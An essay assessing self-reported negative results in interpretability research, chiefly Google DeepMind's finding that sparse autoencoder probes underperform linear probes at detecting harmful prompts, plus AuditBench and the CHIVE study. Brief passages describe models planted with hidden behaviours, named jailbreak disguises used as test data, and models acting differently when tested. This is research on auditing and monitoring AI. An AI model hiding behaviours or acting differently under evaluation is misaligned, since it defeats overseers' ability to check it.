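# How far to believe interpretability teams that report their own failures

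## Interpretability methods and the failures their authors reported

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a model behaves as it does, mostly by examining the numbers inside it. The field exists because developers design a training process, and that process, rather than any programmer, determines how the finished model turns a question into an answer. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. A team that could read those mechanisms might notice that a model was deceiving its users, or predict how it would act in an untested situation.

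Since 2025, teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published evidence against methods they had helped build or promote. The strength of that evidence depends partly on who reports it and partly on the methods themselves.

### Activations, latents and probes

When a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Each position in the list is, loosely speaking, a neuron. Many neurons respond to more than one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work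 as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to unpack those combinations. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few parts:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations and b is a fixed offset. Each d is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the neurons, and each f is the strength of that pattern, which is never negative. A direction together with its strength is a latent (many papers call it a "feature"). An SAE usually has far more latents than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues worked on a layer of 512 neurons, studied one SAE with 4,096 latents closely and trained others with as many as 131,072. Training penalises the SAE for the squared difference between the original activations and the rewritten ones, and for the total strength of its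 latents. The second penalty keeps most latents at zero for any given piece of text.

In an invented example with three neurons and five latents, the activation is (3.1, 5.2, 1.5), the offset is zero, and only latents A and B are active.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A: strength 5 × direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Latent B: strength 2 × direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
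| Sum of the two | 3.0 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Actual activation | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Left over | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Two strengths now replace three raw numbers, which is only a small saving, but in a real model a few dozen active latents may replace thousands of neurons. The latents have no labels at first. To label latent A, researchers (or a language model working for them) collect the passages on which it is strongest and look for what they share. If the passages all mention bridges, they label A the "bridge" latent.

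Anyone who looks only at an SAE's latents misses whatever part of the activations the SAE fails to reconstruct, and that part can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A linear probe is a much simpler tool. The researcher collects labelled examples, such as requests marked harmful or harmless, records the model's activations on each, and fits one weight per neuron so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. With weights of 1, −1 and 2, the activation in the table gives 3.1 − 5.2 + 3.0 = 0.9. If the cut-off is zero, the probe classes the request as harmful. A probe detects only the property the researcher labelled, whereas an SAE needs no labels and might find a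 concept nobody was looking for. This is a large part of why researchers accepted SAEs even though an SAE typically has more parameters than the layer it is meant to explain.

### Why hopes rose, and why nobody could easily check them

Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good decomposition would let researchers watch for a particular latent, change a model's behaviour predictably by turning latents up or down, and show that a model was using a given property of its input. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently developed a similar method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Both groups worked on small models. In 2024, Anthropic announced that it had extracted millions of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial products. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when researchers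 amplified it, Claude's answers described Claude as the bridge. Others responded to scam emails, bugs in code, or text about secrecy and power-seeking.

The company hoped to use such latents to monitor models for dangerous behaviour and steer them away from it, but conceded in the same announcement that it had not yet shown that the latents could improve safety. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the family of methods that includes SAEs was by January 2025 the most popular way of decomposing a model without labelled data.

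That popularity rested on evidence that is hard to evaluate. An engineer can test a spam filter on emails already known to be spam or not, but an SAE can't be tested this way because nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model really uses. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that a definite list exists. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric they could use to judge whether their SAE was working, and found none that satisfied them.

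Reading the labels is a weaker check than it seems, because people find plausible explanations even for directions chosen at random. In one study that Sharkey and colleagues describe, annotators gave very different meanings to the same direction in BERT, an older language model, depending on which dataset the examples came from. The bridge experiment is better evidence because changing the latent changed the model's behaviour, but it establishes only that this one direction affects that behaviour. The rest of the dictionary could still be wrong, and a method that takes less compute might have found the same direction.

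For these reasons some researchers turned to downstream tasks, meaning tasks that can be described without mentioning interpretability. "Detect harmful requests" qualifies, while "find latents that people can label" does not. Such a test also needs a baseline, a simpler method to compare against. If an SAE catches 90 per cent of harmful requests but a linear probe catches 99 per cent with a fraction of the compute, there is little reason to use the SAE for that task (the figures are invented). Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to serve ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible. Comparisons with baselines, on tasks that researchers had not chosen to favour their own method, were still fairly uncommon when Sharkey and colleagues wrote their review.

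Smith and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE might describe a model correctly and still fail a downstream test, because the researcher is looking for a concept that the model does not represent as a single unit. A failure is therefore good evidence that the method did not help with that task, but weaker evidence that it describes the model incorrectly.

### Three disclosures

Three publications serve as test cases. In March 2025 Smith and colleagues reported that SAEs were worse than linear probes at recognising harmful requests, most clearly when the requests were disguised in ways that the training data did not include. They said they would give fundamental SAE research lower priority.

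In February 2026, Anthropic and its partners released a benchmark called *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted hidden behaviours in 56 models and had an AI agent search for them with different tools. The agent did best with black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. It did worse with white-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, and SAEs gave little benefit.

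The third is the CHIVE study from Anthropic and its Fellows Program, reported in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026). An AI agent had to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. It predicted no better with any of three tools that read activations than it did by reading the transcript alone.

All three contain a self-reported negative result, meaning a finding that a method failed or gave no advantage, published by people who had developed or promoted it. Smith and colleagues tested SAEs that their own team had trained and released. CHIVE used an SAE, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and a natural-language autoencoder (which describes an activation in ordinary prose). CHIVE's four authors had all co-written the paper that introduced the activation oracles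 it used, and three of them had co-written the paper on the natural-language autoencoder. AuditBench fits the definition less closely, because Anthropic had done a great deal to promote SAEs but the ones its benchmark tested came from another company, Goodfire.

### Who does this work, and who pays for it

The review by Sharkey and colleagues has 29 authors, who fairly represent the field at the start of 2025. They came from companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire), independent research groups such as Apollo Research and EleutherAI, and universities including Harvard, MIT and Tel Aviv. The three disclosures come mainly from companies.

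Five of AuditBench's eleven authors list Anthropic as their affiliation, five list the Anthropic Fellows Program, and one lists the University of Freiburg and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Fellows are not ordinary employees, but they depend on the company. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered a stipend of 3,850 US dollars a week, about 15,000 dollars a month for computing, and mentoring by its own researchers. The goal was a public output such as a paper. In the CHIVE study, Adam Karvonen, who lists the Fellows Program as his affiliation, proposed the initial idea, ran every experiment and wrote the paper, while Samuel Marks of Anthropic supervised.

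These papers also share authors. Marks co-wrote both the AuditBench and CHIVE papers. Arthur Conmy co-wrote the Google DeepMind report in 2025 and is listed under Anthropic on the AuditBench paper. Three disclosures from these teams are therefore not three fully independent pieces of evidence about how the field behaves.

Their employers also use these methods. In their own summary of the CHIVE study, Karvonen and colleagues say that Anthropic often applies similar tools when it prepares its system cards, the documents in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release. A finding that the tools add nothing therefore bears on the company's published claims about its products.

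### Believing the finding and trusting the reporter

The people who report a failure usually know more about it than anyone else, including how many versions of the method they tried, which tasks they considered and dropped, and how hard they worked on each side of the comparison. Before comparing SAEs with probes, Smith and colleagues used the SAEs to find and remove misleading patterns in their data, such as questions appearing only in the harmless examples. This cleaning also helped the probes, so the comparison slightly understated the value of SAEs, which an outsider could not have known from the final scores alone.

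But the same people chose the task, the baseline and the wording, and they have a stake in the result that could lead them to understate or overstate the failure. Researchers who have spent years on a method may want to soften the bad news. Others may already have decided to move on, and a harsh verdict on the old method makes their new direction look wise. Reporting a failure can also earn them credit for candour.

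It helps to separate whether a finding is true from what its publication shows about the team, since a frank report tends to blur the two questions.

Two hypothetical laboratories each run ten tests of a method, and eight of the ten fail in each laboratory. The first publishes all ten results. The second publishes its two successes and one failure that embarrasses nobody. If the first laboratory's results include the same failure, both reports of it are equally good evidence about that test, and a reader who sees only one paper reporting it cannot tell which laboratory wrote it. How far the second laboratory deserves trust depends largely on the seven failures it left out of its paper.

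An honest team can also wrongly report that a method fails, because it tuned the method badly or gave it an unsuitable task. Sheshadri and colleagues write that more work on drawing out the tools' capabilities would probably raise their agent's scores, but their honesty doesn't help us estimate by how much.

Readers need different evidence to judge a finding than to judge the team that reported it. They can judge the finding by the task, the baseline, the number of trials and whether others can repeat the work. Someone who distrusts Anthropic altogether can download the AuditBench models and rerun the tests. Judging the team requires looking outside the paper at what else the team found, when it reported the failure and what it did afterwards.

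Smith and colleagues measured their probes partly on an internal set of chat training examples, so nobody outside Google can rerun that comparison exactly. Other researchers working in parallel on SAEs and probes found similar results, which makes the general result easier to believe. Readers still have to rely on the team's word for the exact size of the gap in this experiment.

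## Establishing what exactly failed

The Google DeepMind report of March 2025 presents a measurement of one property of prompts, read from one layer of one model. Smith and colleagues also judge that interpretability researchers have probably put too much effort into SAEs. They do not claim that the measurement alone justifies this judgment, but the two appear a few lines apart in the opening summary, and readers can easily remember them as a single finding.

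### The experiment

The team chose a task on which it thought SAEs might help. A linear probe can use any pattern across thousands of neurons that separates its training examples, including patterns that are coincidences of the dataset. A probe that uses only a few SAE latents, each standing for a recognisable concept, should have fewer such coincidences available to it. If so, it should generalise better to out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning test data that differ in kind from the training data.

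The team tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B IT, a Google chat model with nine billion parameters. A prompt counted as harmful if the user was asking for something that would do or enable harm, whether or not the model refused. The team read the model's activations at layer 20, where probes worked most reliably.

To make the task hard, the team disguised both harmful and harmless prompts. It combined harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. It also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in them. Some disguises appeared only in the OOD test.

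| | Training and validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), prompts that only sound toxic, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | "AIM", a role play, a "cocky genius" persona, and a string of characters found by an algorithm | "Evil confidant" and a prompt by a jailbreaker known as Pliny |
| Innocent disguises | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms |
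| Examples | 4,046 for training and 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The baseline was a linear probe on the raw activations. The team compared it with probes that used a single SAE latent and "k-sparse" probes that used k latents, with k between 2 and 50. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Nobody would use these probes in practice, but they help show whether the SAE preserves the information the task needs.

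The SAEs were trained on general text, not on the model's own chat replies, so the team worried that they lacked concepts specific to chat. It trained them further on chat transcripts and also tried training new ones from scratch. Both helped by about the same amount, and further variations made no clear difference. This makes it less likely that the SAEs lost merely because the team had put too little work into them.

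### What the scores were

The team scored its probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three harmful prompts score 9, 7 and 4, and three harmless ones score 5, 2 and 1, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

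The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution examples. It ordered nearly every pair correctly, even with jailbreaks that were not in its training data.

No single latent matched it, and further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The k-sparse probes did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but worse on the out-of-distribution set. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because using few latents was supposed to make the probes hold up better on unfamiliar data.

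The probes on reconstructions showed a similar pattern. On familiar test data, their AUROC was only 0.0018 below the ordinary linear probe's with the original SAE and 0.0024 below it with the chat-trained one. On OOD data, the gaps were 0.048 and 0.039. The ordinary probe scored 0.999 there, so the reconstruction probes scored about 0.95 and 0.96. They misordered about 50 and 40 pairs in every thousand, compared with about one for the ordinary probe.

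The team takes this as a sign that the SAEs discard information about harmful intent. That is the natural reading, but the reconstructions might still contain the information while the probe, fitted only to the training prompts, learns a direction that doesn't generalize to new ones. Training a probe directly on reconstructions of OOD prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

The summary at the top of the report is harsher than its results section on all three comparisons.

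| Probe | Summary | Results section |
|---|---|---|
| One latent | Much worse, and unable to fit the training examples | Below the linear probe, though the best chat-trained latent comes close in some cases |
| Several latents | About 20 needed to fit the training examples; distinctly worse on OOD data | Gap largely closes from 5 latents upwards; a small one generally remains |
| Linear probe on the reconstruction | Significantly worse on OOD data | Generally slightly worse |

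The figures of 20 and 5 latents may not contradict each other, because fitting the training examples is a different standard from coming near the linear probe, and the number needed also depends on which SAE the team used. Smith and colleagues do not reconcile them. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know how an SAE represents harmful intent, since five latents would be much closer than twenty to the original hope of a few clean concepts. In both passages, the SAE probes lost ground on OOD data and the linear probe did not. That finding is safe to cite, but the phrase "distinctly worse" is less reliable.

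### A test that SAEs could hardly win

The baseline scored 0.999, so the SAE probes could beat it by at most 0.001, and the comparison could hardly have come out in their favor.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) met a milder form of this problem in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes to recognise deception in a Llama model and tested them on three unfamiliar datasets. The ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on one dataset, and they called that comparison uninformative because it left so little room for improvement. The same probe scored only 0.706 and 0.606 on the other two. They then had a language model describe the main directions in which the activations varied and pick out those that seemed to express deception in general. A probe using only those directions scored 0.881 and 0.662 on the same two datasets.

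These directions came from principal component analysis, a much older technique, and the experiment covered one model and one training set, so it does not show that SAEs are useful. It suggests that readable directions can help when an ordinary probe generalises badly. Smith's team had hoped for that kind of benefit, but its linear probe generalised too well to leave room for improvement.

However, a ceiling effect does not explain the loss, because the SAE probes could also have scored 0.999 and fell short. The team did not require a win either, and would have found a near-tie encouraging if the SAE probe worked in a substantially different way. The loss is therefore real, but it is still unclear whether SAEs help on tasks where linear probes struggle.

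Such tasks may be common, even for harmful prompts. Some other work does find the property easy to read. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), which used its probe to make fine-tuning safer, reports an AUROC above 0.9 on held-out data. But in *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were nearly perfect on familiar datasets but whose accuracy collapsed on others. They concluded that the probes had learned typical phrasings and trigger words.

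Their figures are not directly comparable with 0.999, because accuracy depends on the cut-off and AUROC does not. In the example with six prompts, a cut-off of 3 catches every harmful prompt but raises one false alarm, while a cut-off of 6 raises no false alarms but misses one harmful prompt. The AUROC is 0.89 either way. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a cut-off chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged between 29 and 42 per cent of the benign ones that merely sounded harmful. Smith's team included such prompts in its OOD test, and its probe still ranked them almost perfectly. The score of 0.999 is best treated as a result for that probe on that test set, not as a guarantee that a linear probe will work as a monitor elsewhere.

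The linear probe also benefited from SAEs, because the team had used them to clean the data. An SAE latent that responded to question marks revealed the questions in the harmless examples. Smith and colleagues say that the cleaning "slightly stacks the deck against SAEs".

The team thinks it could have found the problem by other means, given more time, but both kinds of probe in the published comparison benefited from an SAE. An engineer who dropped SAEs altogether because of this result would need another way to clean the data. Scores for both probes on the uncleaned data would show how much the cleaning helped.

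### From one lost comparison to an over-invested field

The report supports, or at least asserts, four claims of increasing reach:

- On this task, SAE probes did worse than a linear probe.
- These SAEs do not capture the concept of harmful intent in a usable form.
- SAEs are unlikely to be a game-changer for interpretability.
- The field has over-invested in SAEs.

The scores are enough to support the claim about the task without any theory of what SAEs do, though a bug in the code or bad labels could still make it wrong. The claim is also narrow, and Smith and colleagues say they cannot confidently extend it to every OOD setting, let alone to other uses of SAEs.

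Claiming that the SAEs fail to capture the concept requires explaining the loss, and the team offers several explanations without choosing among them. First, the model may have no simple representation of harmful intent, since what counts as harmful depends partly on the values of whoever wrote the labels. Even a flawless SAE would then have no small set of latents that matched the labels, although it would be odd in that case that a linear probe generalised so well. Second, the concept may be simple, but the SAEs may have learned its components badly or missed some of them. Third, the SAEs may represent accidental patterns as faithfully as meaningful ones, so that nothing makes a sparse probe favour the meaningful ones. The team guesses that the cause is a mixture of these. Only the second explanation would be a plain defect in the SAEs that the team trained.

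Later experiments make such a defect plausible. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested four leading SAE designs on artificial activations generated from a known list of concepts. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the concepts, while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An SAE can evidently reproduce activations fairly well using features that don't match the concepts that generated them.

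*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) traced the fault mainly to the directions that SAEs learn. An SAE has to learn a dictionary of directions and quickly work out which of them are present in each new activation. Replacing the quick step with a slower calculation done afresh for every activation did not close the gap. But when given the true directions, the slower calculation recovered the concepts almost perfectly, even in combinations absent from the training data. An SAE's failure therefore need not be a failure of the broader idea of splitting activations into sparse concepts. Nobody has the true directions for Gemma, though, so this does not prove that its SAEs missed harmful intent in particular.

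The claim that SAEs will not be a game-changer rests mostly on evidence from outside the experiment. The team calls its probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". It pivoted because similar failures had accumulated in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, including those in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), and because SAEs had known defects and few convincing successes. The team argues that if SAEs were a great step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

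This argument rests on an absence of evidence, so its strength depends on how widely people had looked. Few researchers had yet compared SAEs with strong baselines, and Smith and colleagues admit that it was not yet clear which tasks suited SAEs best. The argument is a reasonable forecast, but a few good counterexamples would quickly weaken it.

Over-investment is even harder to establish, because it depends on what the same researchers could have achieved elsewhere. The team argues that the large investment made most sense if SAEs might transform everything else that interpretability researchers want to do, and that this now looks less likely. The report doesn't estimate how much effort went into SAEs or what the alternatives were likely to produce, and the team says that it is speculating. The team did act on its belief and later set out a different strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*,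 but a team's willingness to follow its own advice is only weak evidence that others should.

### Would a perfect SAE have won?

The sharpest criticism came from Marks, the Anthropic researcher who later supervised the CHIVE study. Neel Nanda, last author on the Google DeepMind report, had written on X that the experiment tested two early hopes for SAEs: that they would represent concepts crisply and decompose activations completely. Marks replied that it tested neither. He thought that even if an SAE split activations into understandable concepts with nothing missing, probes using a few of its latents might generalise no better than ordinary probes.

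Suppose that whether a prompt counts as harmful depends on 200 of the model's concepts, each contributing a little, and that a perfect SAE has a latent for every one. A probe limited to 20 latents can't use the other 180, while a linear probe on the raw activations can use all 200. The SAE probe does worse even though the SAE's description of the model has no errors. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a small number of sensible concepts. Marks thought that was worth knowing and thanked the team for finding out, but he considered it a mistake to present the answer as a limitation of SAEs.

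Nanda answered that he had not changed his mind because of the probing result alone. He listed several failed tasks, the growing list of defects, and successes that seemed contrived or limited to discovery. He also defended the result, arguing that if the case for SAEs is practical, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted slightly worse performance, but he took a clear gap to mean that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because the model lacks them or because the SAEs were poor. He added that his team disagreed about how much weight to give the result.

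Marks seems right about the sparse probes, and the report half concedes the point, saying that the team had become much less sure whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on OOD data. In artificial experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, linear probes do fail where the true dictionary succeeds. But the researchers designed the label in those experiments to depend on a single underlying concept, and harmful intent is probably not that simple.

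His objection is weaker against the probes on reconstructions, because they could use everything the SAE had preserved, not just a few latents. An SAE that left nothing out would have reproduced the activations exactly, and the loss of 0.048 or 0.039 would have been zero. So the experiment provides some evidence that these SAEs were incomplete, though the report covers this comparison only briefly.

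Marks's objection was also bad news for interpretability as a whole. He argued that a linear probe is not really an interpretability method when people use it only to sort prompts, because nobody needs to understand the direction it finds. If such a probe beats SAEs, interpretability as a whole is less necessary for the task than people had thought. Arthur Conmy, one of the report's authors, largely agreed and said he had become more pessimistic about interpretability in general.

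A fairer test could follow the advice Marks gives in a later post, *principles for picking practical interpretability projects*. He tells researchers to avoid problems that are easy to detect from a model's inputs and outputs, since ordinary machine learning handles those well, and suggests cases where adequate training data are out of reach. If every X-ray showing pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy one from another, a classifier may learn to recognise the hospital. Collecting better data could mean moving sick patients between hospitals. More training on the same X-rays could not solve the problem, but someone who could see that the classifier was using the hospital could solve it by switching that concept off.

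During the exchange, Marks said he would accept an OOD probing test if people could use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones the probe may use. Smith's team did something close to this when it noticed the question-mark latent, but it corrected the data, which helped both sides of the comparison. If it had left the data alone and blocked the latent in the SAE probe, the test would have been much closer to the one Marks wanted.

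Even that kind of test needs a strong baseline. In *downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks recalls that his own group had used interpretability to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted professions from biographies. He later learned that deleting the gendered words worked about as well.

### Detecting a known concept and discovering an unknown one

Another defence of SAEs is to accept the negative results but limit their scope. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026, first posted in 2025) separate tasks by whether the researcher can name the concept beforehand, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. Detecting harmful intent, steering a model towards a topic and removing its knowledge of biological weapons all begin with a named concept. In other tasks the researcher is trying to find the concept, such as what makes people click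 on a headline or what a model is representing when it finishes the first line of a poem.

They find it unsurprising that SAEs lose to classifiers trained on the original activations when the concept is known. An SAE computes its reconstruction from the activations, so the reconstruction cannot contain more information than they do. With good labels, a classifier will usually do at least as well on the activations as on the reconstruction. Without labels, researchers can't train that classifier, but they can search the SAE's latents for candidate concepts.

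Errors also matter less in discovery. A latent for "surprise" that responds to only half of the surprising headlines is a poor detector, but it can still lead a researcher to wonder whether surprise attracts readers, and then to check by labeling the headlines directly. In one study that Peng and colleagues describe, SAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses about text than prompting a language model or using topic models, and people rated those hypotheses as more helpful.

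The Google DeepMind team does not reject any of this. Its report recommends SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour and faulty datasets, and Nanda told Marks that most of the good applications he knew of were in discovery. The disagreement is over how valuable such uses are. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts could accept their distinction and still see no reason to devote more effort to SAEs.

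The distinction itself calls for caution. The paper drew it after the results were in, so failures and successes fall neatly on opposite sides partly because of how they were sorted. The paper also mentions some newer successes with known concepts. Its authors have a stake in the distinction too, since one of them, Movva, led the study of hypotheses about text that is one of the paper's main examples.

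The other reason is that SAEs also have to be compared with simpler methods when they are used for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such methods could uncover misleading patterns in data about as well as SAEs did, and this was the use that the Google DeepMind team had praised. The AuditBench agent had to find hidden behaviours that nobody had named for it, and SAEs still gave it little benefit. A known property such as harmful intent is therefore a poor test of what SAEs do best, but they won't necessarily do better than the alternatives at finding unknown properties.

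## Weighing what the report cost its authors

Smith's team had trained and released the SAEs that performed worse than a linear probe, and many readers will believe its report more readily for that reason. The team had hoped the SAEs would work, while a critic who says they failed may only be repeating an old opinion. Courts reason similarly when they admit a "statement against interest", a damaging remark that someone made about themselves out of court, because people seldom say such things unless they think them true.

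This only works if the statement really was against the speaker's interest. For the Google DeepMind team that is less obvious than it looks.

### When a costly statement is good evidence

A costly signal is informative only if it costs more for the people who would be faking it than for everyone else. The economist Michael Spence described this condition in 1973, using education as his example. An employer can't see which applicants are able, but can see who has finished a difficult course. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the course raises a worker's pay by 5, and that the effort costs an able worker 3 and a less able one 8. Only the able workers will take it, so the employer learns something from the certificate even if the course teaches nothing useful. If the effort cost everyone 3, everyone would take the course and the employer would learn nothing from the certificate.

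A team could report a failure its method did not really have, perhaps because it wanted an excuse to stop working on it. Such a team can write "we were wrong" about as easily as an honest one. But a team that drops a working method gives up future results and risks watching a rival succeed with it, while a team that drops a useless one loses little. The decision to put SAE research aside is therefore better evidence of a real failure than the admission that came with it.

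Bayes' rule shows how much difference the reporter makes. It gives the probability that the method fails, once a reader has learned that someone reported a failure:

P(fails | report) = P(fails) × P(report | fails) ÷ [P(fails) × P(report | fails) + P(works) × P(report | works)]

The table applies the rule to three kinds of reporter. All the probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

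| Who reports the failure | Chance of a report if the method fails | Chance of a report if it works | Belief of a reader who began at 50% | Belief of a reader who began at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed proponent | 0.40 | 0.02 | 95% | 83% |
| Critic | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73% | 40% |
| Proponent who already has a new agenda | 0.60 | 0.15 | 80% | 50% |

If a committed proponent reports a failure, a reader who began at 50 per cent ends up 95 per cent confident that it is real. The calculation is (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.20 / 0.21. The critic is twice as likely as the committed proponent to report a real failure, but also reports many that are not real. The reader's confidence changes according to the ratio between the chance of reporting a real failure and the chance of reporting one that is not real. That ratio is 20 to 1 for the committed proponent, 4 to 1 for the proponent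 with a new agenda and less than 3 to 1 for the critic.

The 95 per cent figure depends almost entirely on the assumed 0.02 chance that a committed proponent would wrongly report failure. If that chance were 0.05, the figure would be 89 per cent, and at 0.10 it would be 80 per cent, no better than for the proponent with a new agenda.

That 0.02 also has to include honest mistakes, such as a bug or a badly tuned SAE. Reluctance gives some protection against these because people look for errors in results they dislike, but it doesn't help with flaws that nobody on the team can see. Smith and colleagues retrained their SAEs on chat data before accepting the negative result. A team keen to abandon SAEs might have stopped at the first result.

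The example also assumes the reader learns only that somebody reported a failure. Once other people can repeat the test, it matters much less who ran it first.

### Which kind of proponent Google DeepMind was

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had been committed to SAEs. In its first progress update, the team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, that the team had spent most of 2024 on the technique. It had also released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs trained on Google's Gemma models.

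By publishing, the team risked the credit that that year of work might still bring, including citations, users for Gemma Scope and the standing of researchers whom others associated with SAEs. The year itself was gone whether or not the team published, so it doesn't count as a loss caused by the report. Silence would have protected the credit only for a while, since other groups were getting poor results too. The line of tools also continued after the report, with a successor, Gemma Scope 2, following in December 2025.

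The report also brought the team gains. The forum "curated" the post, adding it to a list of recommended reading, and announced this in the same comment thread where Marks set out his objections. The announcement praised the post for reporting negative results and explaining the change of direction that followed from them. On Nanda, Conmy and colleagues' *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, a list of the team's posts, the negative report has 117 points, compared with 80 and 73 for the two versions of the first progress update. Forum votes are a crude measure, and the posts are about a year apart, but the bad news clearly did not make the team unpopular.

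The report also helped justify a new direction. Smith and colleagues said they meant instead to compare the internals of related models, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

Nanda has described another incentive. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said he wanted Google DeepMind's safety team to have credibility with decision makers. They will believe the team's warnings about frightening demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour if it also tells them when a demonstration isn't really frightening. He was talking about demonstrations, not SAEs, but a team has the same reason to be frank about its methods.

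This incentive makes a report of failure more believable than forum praise does. People who admire candour may reward any confession, whether or not the method failed, which encourages false reports as well as true ones. Decision makers who will eventually find out what works have reason to reward only accurate reports. Praise for candour therefore raises both chances in the table, while a reputation for accuracy makes true reports of failure more likely and false ones less likely.

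When the team designed the experiment, it looked like a committed proponent of SAEs, and it chose a task on which it expected them to do well. It had also included negative results in its first progress update, when SAEs were still its main business, so its candour predated its change of plans. By the time it published in March 2025, it had other plans, though it wrote that it was not committing to giving up on SAEs and could imagine returning to them if a promising direction appeared. But by July, Wiblin was summarising Nanda's view as being that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

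The team behind the March report therefore falls somewhere between the committed proponent and the proponent with a new agenda, depending on the claim. Other researchers could contradict the claim that SAE probes do worse than linear probes by running a similar test on Gemma, so a false report would have been risky. The claim that the field has over-invested in SAEs is harder to disprove, and it also gives the most support to a new agenda. The team's history with SAEs should earn it a good deal of extra trust on the first claim and much less on the second.

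The support from parallel work needs a similar discount. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the Google DeepMind report and the five-author probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues. If two unconnected teams each supplied evidence of 4 to 1, a reader could multiply the ratios to get 16 to 1, which would raise a belief of 50 per cent to 94. Teams that share members also share some hopes and plans, so their combined evidence is worth less. The probing study still adds some evidence because it used its own datasets and baselines.

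### The admission of "significant tactical errors"

The team gave its fullest account of its change of mind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. It had previously aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. The team says it now starts from a goal that would help advanced AI turn out well, which it calls a North Star, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they know that someone is testing them. It then looks for a "proxy task", something researchers can measure on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only when those fail.

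The team's work on SAEs is the main cautionary example. The team thinks it made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by judging progress on how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with few active latents. A perfect score would have been wonderful, but nobody knew how much a small improvement in an imperfect score mattered. The team feels it learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could provide an interpretable description of any activation. Nanda said much the same in his talk, calling the metrics "pretty mediocre".

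Few research teams write so frankly about a year of their own work. But the team admits only that it should have measured progress with proxy tasks, not that it was wrong to try SAEs. The essay urges other researchers to use proxy tasks, so the admission is also the main argument for the team's new programme. Because the team gains from making it, the admission should be classed with those of proponents who have a new agenda.

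Other passages are harder to explain as salesmanship, because a team that only wanted to discredit SAEs could have left them out. The essay mentions work that found SAEs better than the alternatives for detecting personal information, although they did worse when the data were only in English. It also repeats that SAEs are good at finding things researchers did not expect.

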